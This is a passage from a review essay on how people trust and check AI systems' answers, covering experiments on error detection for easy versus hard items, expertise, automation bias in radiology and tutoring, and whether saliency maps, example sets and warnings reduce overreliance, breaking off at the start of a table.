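In target detection, errors on easy items could reduce trust more partly because people catch more of them. Someone searching a picture for a target can often see that the aid has missed an obvious one, but may never notice that it has missed a faint one. The mathematics experiment rules out this explanation because Dreyfuss and Raux told their participants whether ChatGPT had been right.

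### Trust measured after every trial

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, recorded trust much more closely, asking 75 participants to rate their trust in an automated aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. (This Yang is not the author of the barn experiment.) The participants first looked at 150 pictures. On each trial they saw two pictures, chose the one they remembered, and received the aid's recommendation. They then made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

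Whether a person's first choice was right is a rough sign of whether they found the trial easy. This is closer to the expectation claim than an average difficulty score is, although people choosing between two pictures will sometimes be right by luck.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
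| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Yang, Schemanske and Searle predicted that an error by the aid would reduce trust more when the person could do the task alone. They compared the first two rows and found a difference in the predicted direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = .07). The people in the first row had been right until the aid's advice led them to change their answer, whereas those in the second row would have been wrong anyway. The extra loss of trust could therefore come from resentment at bad advice rather than from how easy the trial was.

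The third row supports this reading. These people recognised the picture, ignored the wrong recommendation and ended up right. If errors on easy items always reduced trust more, they should have lost more trust than the people who didn't recognise the picture, but on average they lost slightly less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that errors on easy items are especially damaging to trust, and better evidence that people judge an aid by how things turned out for them. The gap between −5.0 and −3.7 was statistically significant (p = .01).

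The results for the aid's successes fit the single-ability model better. Trust rose more when the aid corrected someone's wrong first choice (+1.9) than when it agreed with a right one (+1.2), a highly significant difference. An aid that succeeds where a person failed has done something hard by that person's standards. It has also helped that person, which ChatGPT did not do for the mathematics participants.

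An error lowered trust two to four times as much as a success raised it. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, one error may undo the gains from the last few successes, but many successes occur between errors. By the end, average trust was 82 in the group with the most reliable aid and 57 in the group with the least reliable one. An early error on an easy item need not lower trust permanently if people keep using the aid.

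### Whether repeated experience corrects the belief

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can prevent people from correcting a wrong belief about where a system is reliable, even when they use the system. Suppose a firm tries an AI system on hard tasks, and its managers think in terms of a single ability. If the system does better than the human staff, the managers conclude that it must be better at easy tasks too and give it all the work. If it does worse, they conclude that it is worse at everything and give it none. With full projection, using the system only where it is better is never a stable choice.

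An experiment in August 2024 used two kinds of mathematics problem. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give it only the hard problems. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to the AI or to a random person, and after each choice they saw whether the chosen solver had succeeded. They then decided who should solve a final batch of ten problems of each kind.

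Half of the participants saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half saw a "black box", which the instructions described without mentioning humans. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage projection.

| Final decision | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
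| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = .016 and p = .046). More than half of the participants found the best plan even with the human-like AI, so feedback corrected the belief for many people. A third still gave the AI the easy problems after up to 30 chances to see how it did on them. Participants chose how many of those chances to use, and someone who always gave easy problems to a person never saw the AI fail one.

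These participants had little reason to be careful. On average, giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2 of the final 20 problems, about one fewer than the 14.4 the best plan would solve. Some people may have chosen the AI for everything because it was simpler.

Presenting the AI as a black box also made people more doubtful of it in general, which would reduce its use on easy problems whatever they thought about difficulty. But the difference between the groups remained about as large when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial estimates. The final estimates also suggest that the presentation affected projection. People in the human-like group who rated Morgan highly on one kind of problem still tended to rate it highly on the other, while in the black-box group estimates for easy and hard problems were unrelated.

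The table comes from a second, smaller sample. In the first, with 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people. They repeated the experiment with the labels "grade school" and "high school", and the best choice then became more common. This makes sense, since people can project human difficulty only if they have some idea of it, but the clearer result came after they changed the design.

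Participants in Kelly and colleagues' trivia study were also slow to learn an AI system's strengths and weaknesses. They adjusted their general estimate of it within the first four to six sets. But after all 16, they still underestimated how much its scores differed between topics, and expected its scores on art, video games, cities and mathematics to rise and fall together much more than another person's would. So they thought of the AI system as having something like a single ability, although they barely linked its difficulties to their own.

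### Parents and a chatbot's strange mistakes

In a field study, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey picks an answer from a collection that people have checked instead of writing its own, and sometimes it picks one that belongs to a different question. In the summer of 2024, the researchers had 905 parents and expectant parents read five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not.

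Half of the participants saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other half saw mistakes that a person would hardly ever make. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which brand of baby food is best. Other parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless. A human adviser could give the first answer after mishearing the question, but would have to be very confused to give the second.

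The stranger mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot link, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second asked the chatbot a question. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

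This experiment varied how human a mistake looked, not how easy the question was. The two are related, because failing a question that anyone could answer is one way of making an inhuman mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux think the participants overreacted, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange mismatch only shows that it measures similarity differently from people. But the participants also had a point, because someone who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food learns that Dewey can completely miss the subject of a plain question, and can't tell how often that happens.

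## Experiments in which people check an answer already given

Knowing a category well should make an error easier to spot once the classifier's label is visible, as the helpfulness ratings in Celar and Byrne's experiments suggested. But people might also assume that a classifier can't have got an easy picture wrong, and accept its label without looking closely.

### Everyday objects, dogs and birds

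The closest tests come from two experiments that mainly studied explanations. Both included participants who saw no explanation, whose answers show how well people check labels for more and less familiar things.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a photograph with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Of those who saw no explanation, 30 judged photographs from ImageNet, many of which show everyday objects, and 35 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) ran a similar experiment with photographs from ImageNet and of 200 bird species, with 60 people judging each set. Half of the labels in the table below were wrong.

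| Photographs | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2021) | 39% | 86% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| Dog breeds (2021) | 58% | 75% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| ImageNet (2022) | 29% | 92% | 1.96 | −0.42 |
| Bird species (2022) | 59% | 90% | 1.05 | −0.75 |

(The 2022 figures for ImageNet are a calculation from two published totals. People judged 81.56% of the labels correctly and accepted 60.44% of them, which is only possible if they accepted about 92% of the correct labels and 29% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for birds reproduces the published rates. The values of d′ and c come from group averages, so they are approximate.)

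In both experiments, people accepted far fewer wrong labels on ImageNet. Their odds of catching an error were about 2.2 times as high there as on dogs, and 3.5 times as high as on birds. In Yang and colleagues' forecasting experiment, by contrast, people found errors harder to foresee on familiar pairs.

The values of d′ suggest that people missed more errors on dogs and birds mainly because they were worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. Their tendency to accept labels, measured by c, was about the same for dogs as for ImageNet. It was stronger for birds, so people may also have missed errors on birds because they accepted the classifier's label when they didn't know the answer.

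### What else differs between the photographs

Barns and Yorkshire terriers differ in more than how familiar they are. Dog breeds look alike, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen left out the dog photographs that the classifier had labelled as something other than a dog. Every wrong label on a dog photograph therefore named another breed, which can be hard to rule out even for someone who often sees dogs.

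The most frequently missed errors fit this account. In the bird experiment, people who were shown no explanations most often missed a Forster's tern labelled "common tern", which 17 people accepted. Even on ImageNet, most of the photographs that people found hardest to judge showed carnivores, a group that includes dozens of dog breeds.

The classifier's displayed confidence doesn't explain the gap between dogs and ImageNet. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used equal numbers of photographs at low, medium and high confidence, and people accepted more wrong labels for dogs at every level:

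| Classifier's confidence in its wrong label | Accepted on ImageNet | Accepted for dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 21% | 33% |
| Medium | 41% | 67% |
| High | 57% | 74% |

The way the experiments taught and selected participants may also have affected the results. Before each trial, participants saw sample photographs of the category that the classifier had named. They saw three for ImageNet and dogs but six for birds, which would have made up for some of their ignorance about birds. Participants also had to pass a set of clear-cut trials, getting 10 out of 10 right for ImageNet but only 8 out of 10 for dogs. The people who judged ImageNet's everyday objects were therefore probably a more careful group than those who judged dogs.

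### People who said they knew the category

A fairer comparison keeps the kind of photograph the same. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked participants before each trial whether they already knew the category, apparently the one the classifier had named. The table combines all participants, including four groups that saw visual aids.

| Photographs | Share of trials with a known category | Accuracy when known | Accuracy when unknown |
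|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79% | 74% | 71% |
| Dog breeds | 43% | 59% | 60% |

People who knew the category were about 3 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet and no more accurate on dogs. Among those who saw no visual aid, the differences were 3.2 and 0.3 points, both well within the range of chance. The gap in accuracy between ImageNet and dogs was much larger, at about 14 points, so much of it is probably due to how alike the dogs look or to something else about the photographs.

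But this comparison could also hide a real effect. Some people who said they knew a breed may still have confused it with a similar one, and the sample photographs had just shown everyone what the named breed looked like. Also, when the classifier was wrong, participants reported whether they knew the category it had named (a flagpole, for example) rather than the one in the picture (a barn).

The figures also combine right and wrong labels. About two-thirds of the labels in this analysis were wrong, because it includes photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. If people accepted 9 percentage points more labels of both kinds when they knew the category, their accuracy would rise by 9 points on the third of trials with right labels and fall by 9 points on the rest, an overall loss of only 3 points. If knowing the category also made them slightly better at telling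 right labels from wrong ones, the loss could disappear. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen have published their data, so someone could separate the two kinds of label.

### Harder problems and less confident people

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes of increasing difficulty together with an AI system's answer. People relied more on wrong answers when the mazes were harder. Hard mazes differ from easy ones mostly in the work they take to solve. People don't become familiar with a particular maze the way they do with barns, but the result suggests that they accept more errors when checking takes more effort.

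Different people also find different problems hard, and a person's confidence before seeing the AI's answer roughly measures how hard they find a problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual logic puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

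When the AI disagreed with participants, each extra point of confidence multiplied their odds of switching to its answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). For example, if someone with a confidence of 2 switches 60% of the time, someone with a confidence of 5 would switch about 23% of the time. So people who find a problem easy are harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. Participants' average confidence before seeing the AI's answer was 3.66 out of 5, but they had solved only 37% of the puzzles.

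### Experts and novices

Experts usually accept fewer wrong answers than novices, as we would expect if familiarity helps people catch visible errors. But the difference is not always due to better judgement.

In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, which describes how suspicious the image looks. They also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system and was sometimes wrong.

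| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when it was wrong. Even so, they were wrong more than half the time. (Not every mistake was necessarily an acceptance, since a radiologist could reject the suggestion and choose another wrong category.)

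Nourani and colleagues found a similar difference in 2020 with a system that identified insects (*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*). Novices relied too much on the system because they didn't know enough to notice its errors. Experts noticed them, and those who saw errors early trusted the system less for the rest of the session, so noticing an error can affect how an expert treats later answers, including correct ones. Experts who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust better over time.

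### Tutors who rejected more of everything

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student and judged whether it was effective praise, which should mention the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". In some rounds they saw a label from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time. The table gives the results for rounds with no label and rounds with a label but no explanation.

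| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a label, on items that the AI got wrong | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 66% | 76% |
| Correct labels rejected | 21% | 13% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| c | −0.62 | −0.90 |

The tutors accepted fewer wrong labels (p = .034), but they also rejected more correct ones (p = .023). The values of d′, calculated here from the group averages, are almost identical, so the tutors were less willing to accept a label but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

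This lowered their accuracy somewhat. When shown a label, tutors were right 70% of the time and non-tutors 74% (p = .097), while accepting every label would have made them right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people who know a subject better. Without a label, tutors were right 70% of the time and non-tutors 71%, so tutoring experience hadn't made the tutors better at this task. Everyone had also just completed a short course on effective praise. The tutors were younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the non-tutors. Each round included only four wrong labels.

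### Used cars and trivia

In an experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people's self-rated familiarity with judging used-car prices made no measurable difference to how often they were right. The 240 participants first rated their familiarity, then judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. Next to each advertisement was an AI system's verdict, which was right 75% of the time.

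Familiarity with car prices was not significantly associated with making a correct decision (odds ratio 1.01 per standard deviation, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.09, p = .766). But in what appears to be an analysis of only the AI's wrong verdicts, people who were more familiar with car prices rejected the verdict more often (coefficient 0.169, odds ratio about 1.18, p = .025).

These results are compatible. On average, people rejected 39% of the wrong verdicts, and an odds ratio of 1.18 would raise this to about 43%. Since only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, overall accuracy would rise by only about 1 percentage point. The experiment could easily miss a gain that small. The gain would also disappear if the same people rejected about 1.4 percentage points more of the correct verdicts, as the tutors' behaviour suggests they might. The published analysis doesn't show whether they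 did.

Mishra and colleagues also compared people with fairly similar experience. They required participants to have some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Participants rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested whether those ratings were accurate.

Over-reliance was much rarer among experienced trivia players. Gor, Sung and colleagues (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026) studied 23 players in nine teams. On one kind of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped.

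The 1.7% comes from the stricter way of counting over-reliance, so it is not comparable with the tutors' 66%. The players had also committed to an answer in front of their teammates and were competing for prizes.

Gor and colleagues found that trivia teams of middling skill made the best use of the AI, while strong teams tended to reject its correct answers and weak teams tended to accept its wrong ones. On another kind of question, teams could stop an AI teammate from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by leaving it on. The exception was a strong team that silenced its AI too often. With only nine teams, the relationship between skill and reliance could be due to chance, but it resembles the difference between tutors and non-tutors.

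### Why experts still make both kinds of mistake

A simple model explains how an expert can accept fewer wrong answers but still accept many of them. Let *k* be the chance that a person can tell whether a label is right, and let *g* be the chance that they accept it when they can't tell. Then:

wrong labels accepted = (1 − *k*)*g*

correct labels accepted = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

Knowledge raises *k*, which reduces mistakes on both correct and wrong labels. Scepticism lowers *g*, so the person accepts fewer wrong labels but also fewer correct ones. The table shows four imaginary people checking a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

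| Person | *k* | *g* | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting novice | 20% | 80% | 64% | 84% | 74% |
| Sceptical novice | 20% | 60% | 48% | 68% | 65% |
| Trusting expert | 60% | 80% | 32% | 92% | 87% |
| Sceptical expert | 60% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The sceptical expert catches the most errors but is no more accurate overall than someone who accepts every label. The sceptical novice catches more errors than the trusting novice but is less accurate. When the model is applied to the experiment by Chen and colleagues, tutors and non-tutors have nearly the same *k* (13% and 11%), but tutors have a lower *g* (76% against 85%). On these figures, the tutors resemble sceptical novices more than experts.

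An expert could catch every error only if *k* were 100%. It is lower partly because classifiers often make errors on cases that are hard for people too, and knowing a subject well doesn't help much with cases that confuse everyone. Without seeing any label, the tutors were wrong on 52% of the items that the AI got wrong.

Seeing the label can also change an expert's mind. The tutors' error rate on those items rose from 52% without a label to 66% with a wrong one, while the non-tutors' rose from 54% to 76%. The tutors' experience may have made them less easily swayed.

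An AI that makes the same mistake as an expert can also make the mistake harder to correct. When one of the two AI systems agreed with a trivia team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The team must have taken the agreement as confirmation.

People may also reject correct answers because they overestimate their ability to judge them. In the model, they would treat a mistaken judgement as knowledge, so a correct label that contradicted it would look like an error. The puzzle-solvers' confidence, which was high for people who were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, shows how easily this can happen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who overestimated their own ability relied too little on an AI system. Familiarity could have the same effect if it makes people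 overconfident. Someone who sees a Yorkshire terrier every morning may confidently reject the label "silky terrier" when it is right.

### Whether people look less carefully at easy cases

Knowing a category well doesn't help people catch an error if they don't check the label. Someone who sees a barn and expects any competent classifier to recognise it might only glance at the label, or not read it at all. The same person might study a photograph of a terrier for longer because it seems like something a classifier would get wrong. If this happens often enough, familiarity could make people miss more errors even when the label is in front of them.

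Familiarity would have to make people skip many checks to outweigh the benefit of knowing the category. Suppose a person who checks a label carefully recognises 90% of errors in a familiar category and 50% in an unfamiliar one. If they check every label in the unfamiliar category, they would have to skip more than four in nine checks in the familiar one to catch a smaller share of its errors. People might do that with a classifier that had labelled barns correctly for months, but probably not in a short experiment.

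There is little direct evidence that people check familiar cases less carefully. None of these experiments compares how long the same people look at familiar and unfamiliar cases, or records how often they skip a check. Chen and colleagues did measure the time people spent on each item. With a label but no explanation, tutors took 5.9 seconds on average and non-tutors 6.9. Without a label, tutors took 6.7 seconds and non-tutors 7.2. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the tutors accepted fewer wrong labels, so their slightly shorter times are not evidence of carelessness.

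Viewing time is hard to interpret on its own. A person who knows barns needs less time to see that one isn't a flagpole, so a quick answer may reflect skill. To show that people are careless with easy cases, a researcher would need to find that they look for less time and miss errors they would have caught by looking longer. The car-price experiment can't show this because it made everyone wait at least 20 seconds before moving on.

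People accepted 29% to 39% of the wrong labels on ImageNet, which seems like a lot for everyday objects. Some of this may be carelessness, but many of the photographs were ambiguous. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen examined some of the photographs that people had misjudged and that the classifier had labelled with moderate confidence. About 63% of those they examined had a debatable true label. For example, a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it could reasonably have either name, so someone who accepts "monitor" when the official label is "desk" may still have looked carefully.

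The experiments also gave people unusually good reasons to pay attention. Half or more of the labels in the two photograph experiments were wrong, so anyone who accepted them without looking would have done no better than chance. Both experiments excluded people who failed the clear-cut trials, where carelessness is easiest to see. Participants had nothing else to do and worked with the classifier for about an hour at most. Someone who checks labels all day and finds that one barn in a thousand is mislabeled has much less reason to keep checking barns carefully.

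## Whether explanations and warnings weaken the effect

If people miss a classifier's errors because they assume it relies on the same things they do, showing them what it relied on might help. Yang and colleagues tested this by showing participants example photographs, saliency maps (which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to a label), or both.

### Choosing the examples and making the maps

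Yang and colleagues produced both kinds of explanation by Bayesian teaching, which selects the material most likely to lead a learner to a chosen conclusion. In this experiment, that conclusion was the classifier's label, right or wrong. For the barn that the classifier mislabeled as a flagpole, the method selected material that would lead the learner to answer "flagpole".

Each set of examples had four photographs, two from each category. The rule for choosing a set is:

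P_T(τ | y\*, d\*) ∝ f_L(y\* | d\*, τ)

Here d\* is the photograph, y\* is the classifier's label for it, and τ is a possible set of examples. The left side is the chance that the teacher picks that set. The right side is the chance that a simulated learner, given only those four examples, labels the photograph as the classifier does. If one set makes the learner twice as likely as another set does to agree with the classifier, the teacher is twice as likely to pick it.

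The simulated learner was a version of the same network as the classifier. To make "helpful" examples, Yang and colleagues searched up to a million combinations per trial and used sets that gave the learner more than an 80% chance of agreeing with the classifier. For the sets they called "random", this chance was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so about half pointed the learner towards the wrong forecast.

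Examples that help a network may not help a person. In a separate test, 74 people saw a photograph and two pairs of examples from its category, and picked the pair they thought had influenced the classifier more. They chose helpful pairs over misleading ones 64% of the time, but over randomly drawn ones only 53% of the time.

The maps apply the same idea to pixels. The researchers covered each photograph with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and recorded the probability the network still assigned to the label. The map is the average of the masks, weighted by those probabilities, so a region scores highly if the label's probability tends to stay high when that region is visible. Averaging matters because a single mask can miss relevant regions. In a photograph of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one of them is enough for the network to label the photograph "goldfish", but the average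 reveals all seven.

Participants saw the map in one of two forms. One laid colours over the picture, from red for important regions to blue for unimportant ones. The other blurred the unimportant regions by replacing each pixel with the average of a patch up to 30 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

### More errors foreseen, fewer correct answers

The main comparison is between the 76 people who saw no explanation and 66 who saw both helpful examples and maps. Both groups saw the category names.

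| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (fidelity on model hits) | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Specificity (fidelity on model errors) | 32.54% | 43.98% |
| Overall fidelity | 49.83% | 55.04% |

All three differences were statistically significant. People given explanations foresaw more of the classifier's errors and fewer of its correct answers, and the explanations helped some people much more than others. Even with explanations, the average participant missed more than half of the errors.

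Most of the improvement on errors seems to have come from the maps. Across all 631 participants, maps raised the odds of foreseeing an error (coefficient 0.43) and lowered the odds of foreseeing a correct answer (−0.56). Showing examples had no significant effect on either. Helpful examples did better than "random" ones when the classifier was right (0.77), but not significantly better when it was wrong (0.06, p = .08). So the teaching rule didn't clearly succeed in the cases that matter most here, where the examples have to lead people to a false label. The gain on correct answers may also be partly due to the comparison, since half of the "random" sets were misleading.

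### Flatter familiarity slopes

Yang and colleagues say their most compelling evidence is that explanations weakened the link between familiarity and fidelity. The next table shows how much each kind of explanation changed the familiarity coefficient, which was 1.10 on hits and −0.92 on errors across all participants.

| | Change in slope on hits | Change in slope on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | −0.51 | +0.70 |
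| Examples | −1.01 | +0.33 |

Every change brings the slope closer to zero. A rough estimate from the group sizes puts the slopes at about 2.1 on hits and −1.6 on errors for people who saw no explanation, and about 0.6 and −0.6 for people who saw both kinds. By that estimate, going from the least to the most familiar pairs divides the odds of foreseeing an error by about five for people who saw no explanation, and by less than two for people who saw both kinds.

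Yang and colleagues think this happens because people project their own judgment onto the classifier less. A map that highlights the weathervane but not the walls shows people that the classifier judges barns differently than they do, so they become willing to predict a mistake on a picture they find easy. Examples should help in another way, by showing people who don't know terriers how the two breeds differ.

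Part of the flattening of the familiarity slope credited to examples may come from missing category names. The 213 people without names, who could make less use of what they knew, were all among the 419 who saw examples, and the published regression allows maps and examples, but not missing names, to change the slope. Maps appeared in about 65% of cases both with and without names, so missing names can't explain the effect of maps.

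Even a real flattening can have several causes. The two-label model shows this with the same invented starting numbers as before. In the model, people label 95% of familiar pictures and 60% of unfamiliar ones correctly, and they forecast their own label 80% of the time.

| What changes | Fidelity on hits, familiar | Fidelity on hits, unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 56% | 21 points |
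| People forecast their own label only 65% of the time | 63.5% | 53% | 10.5 points |
| Pictures become harder to see (own accuracy falls to 72.5% and 55%) | 63.5% | 53% | 10.5 points |
| Examples teach the unfamiliar pair (own accuracy there rises to 77.5%) | 77% | 66.5% | 10.5 points |

In this model, fidelity on errors is 100% minus fidelity on hits, so the gap on errors also halves. Only in the second row do people project less. In the last row they project as much as before, but they now know the unfamiliar pair better, so they miss more of the classifier's errors on it. Yang and colleagues found that examples raised fidelity on hits for unfamiliar pairs and lowered it for familiar ones, with the opposite pattern on errors, so teaching probably accounts for some of the flattening.

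The explanation in the third row could apply to the maps, because blurring hides part of the photograph. Yang and colleagues report that maps lowered participants' "first-order accuracy", with coefficients of −0.56 on hits and −0.43 on errors. But the analysis again treats forecasts as people's own labels, so these are the same figures as the effects on fidelity, with the sign reversed on errors. Nobody measured whether the maps made the photographs harder to recognise. If they did, blurred maps should have had a larger effect than coloured ones, which leave the whole picture visible. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, which is some evidence against this explanation, although they note that the colours can also interfere with the picture.

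### Noise, or a greater readiness to expect errors

Noisier answers can't fully explain the change, because overall fidelity rose to 55.04%. Random answers pull sensitivity and specificity towards 50%, and overall fidelity was already about 50%, so guessing would have left it there. To raise specificity from 33% to 44% by guessing, people would have had to guess on about two-thirds of trials, which would have lowered their sensitivity to about 62%, but it fell only to 79%.

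However, the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the trials, so people who predict errors more often can raise their fidelity without getting better at telling which trials are errors. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. As before, H is sensitivity and F is one minus specificity. Yang and colleagues do not report d′ or c, so the figures below are new calculations from their group averages.

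| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.853 | 0.675 | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| Examples and maps | 0.789 | 0.560 | 0.65 | −0.48 |

Discriminability (d′) rose by only 0.05 from 0.60, and the published confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish that from no rise. The bias towards answering "right" weakened considerably, with c moving from −0.75 to −0.48. Based on these averages, the change in c alone would have raised overall fidelity by about 4.5 percentage points, and both changes together would have raised it by 5.5. So about four-fifths of the improvement could come from people predicting errors more often, without getting better at identifying where they were.

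This is still reduced projection in one sense, since people less often named the label they presumably believed was correct, but it is a much weaker result than learning how the classifier labels barns. The explanations raised fidelity by 11.4 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when it was right, so they raise overall fidelity only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time. With a classifier that is right on 90% of cases, the same participants' overall fidelity would have fallen from about 80% to 75%.

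The calculation averages over people who differed a lot, and it assumes that participants knew the true labels, which is doubtful for the terriers. It also does not show whether c moved more on familiar pairs than on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues' raw data could show that, because each forecast belongs to a pair with a familiarity score.

### Comparing a map with one's own

In the later theory of Yang, Folke and Shafto, people start from projection, then compare the map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label. If it looks more like the one they would have drawn for "flagpole" than the one for "barn", they shift towards "flagpole".

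The theory turns this comparison into a probability:

p(**e** | *c*, **x**) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

This is the chance that a person would give the map **e** as the explanation for labelling image **x** as *c*. "Sim" measures how much the map overlaps the region the person would mark for that label, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The number λ sets how quickly the probability falls as the overlap shrinks. Bayes' rule then combines this probability with the person's forecast before seeing the map.

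Suppose someone gives "barn" an 85% chance and "flagpole" 15%. The map has a similarity of 0.4 to the region they would mark for a barn and 0.8 to the region they would mark for a flagpole. With λ at 4, the map is about five times as probable under "flagpole", and the chance they give to "flagpole" rises from 15% to 47%. (All of these inputs are invented.)

To test the theory, Yang, Folke and Shafto had 65 people outline the region that mattered for the true label of each of 89 images, and 72 others do so for the alternative label. Another 46 people forecast the classifier's labels with maps on the screen, for comparison with the 41 who had forecast without them. The theory's predictions ranked the images in much the same order as people's fidelity (a correlation of .86). Much of that agreement comes from the forecasts without maps, which are the theory's starting point. In a stricter test,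 adding the comparison of maps improved on those forecasts alone (p = .006).

The maps also worked better here than in the first experiment. Fidelity on errors rose from about 33% to 47%, while fidelity on hits fell only from 86% to 83%. By the same kind of calculation, d′ rose from about 0.64 to 0.88 and c moved from −0.76 to −0.51. People were again more willing to forecast errors, but this time they also seem to have got better at telling which forecasts to change. The maps were still far from reliable, since fidelity fell on 33 of the 89 images.

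These results support the part of the theory about comparing maps more than the part about projection. The model starts from the measured forecasts and would work equally well if they came from a general belief that classifiers are usually right.

Yang, Folke and Shafto did not compare familiar categories with unfamiliar ones, but their theory suggests why maps might help more with errors on familiar ones. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier would probably outline the same part of the dog for both, so any map fits both labels equally well and the person's forecast doesn't change. Someone who knows barns and flagpoles would outline very different regions, so a map can be strong evidence for one label. But by the same reasoning, a sensible map should help on familiar pairs when the classifier is right. In the first experiment, maps flattened the slope for those correct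 classifications too. This fits the theory only if the classifier often relied on odd features even when it was right, which Yang, Folke and Shafto say it sometimes does.

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment that, unlike the barn experiment, recorded people's own judgement of each picture. Seven radiology residents and a medical student judged whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, then forecast a classifier's diagnosis. All eight saw examples and maps first. On average, they forecast 6 of 8 diagnoses correctly. The classifier was wrong on half of the cases, so someone who always forecast the true diagnosis would have scored 4. Participants' forecasts followed their own diagnoses when the classifier had found a collapsed lung, but not when it hadn't.

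We cannot tell from this whether explanations overcame projection in people who know the subject, because there was no group without explanations and the published forecasts are not reported separately for the classifier's hits and errors. The maps also showed the probability of a collapsed lung that the classifier had computed for each pixel. Its diagnosis depended on how many pixels scored highly, so a person could forecast it by checking how brightly the map glowed.

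### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

If maps work largely by making people readier to expect errors, a plain warning might have some of the same effect with much less effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments, all checking tasks. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. They practised first, then judged 60 samples with an AI system's label above each one. Ten of the labels were wrong, always on samples with the same 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

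The table shows how often people misjudged samples of the kind that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Mistakes with the AI's wrong label | Mistakes later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
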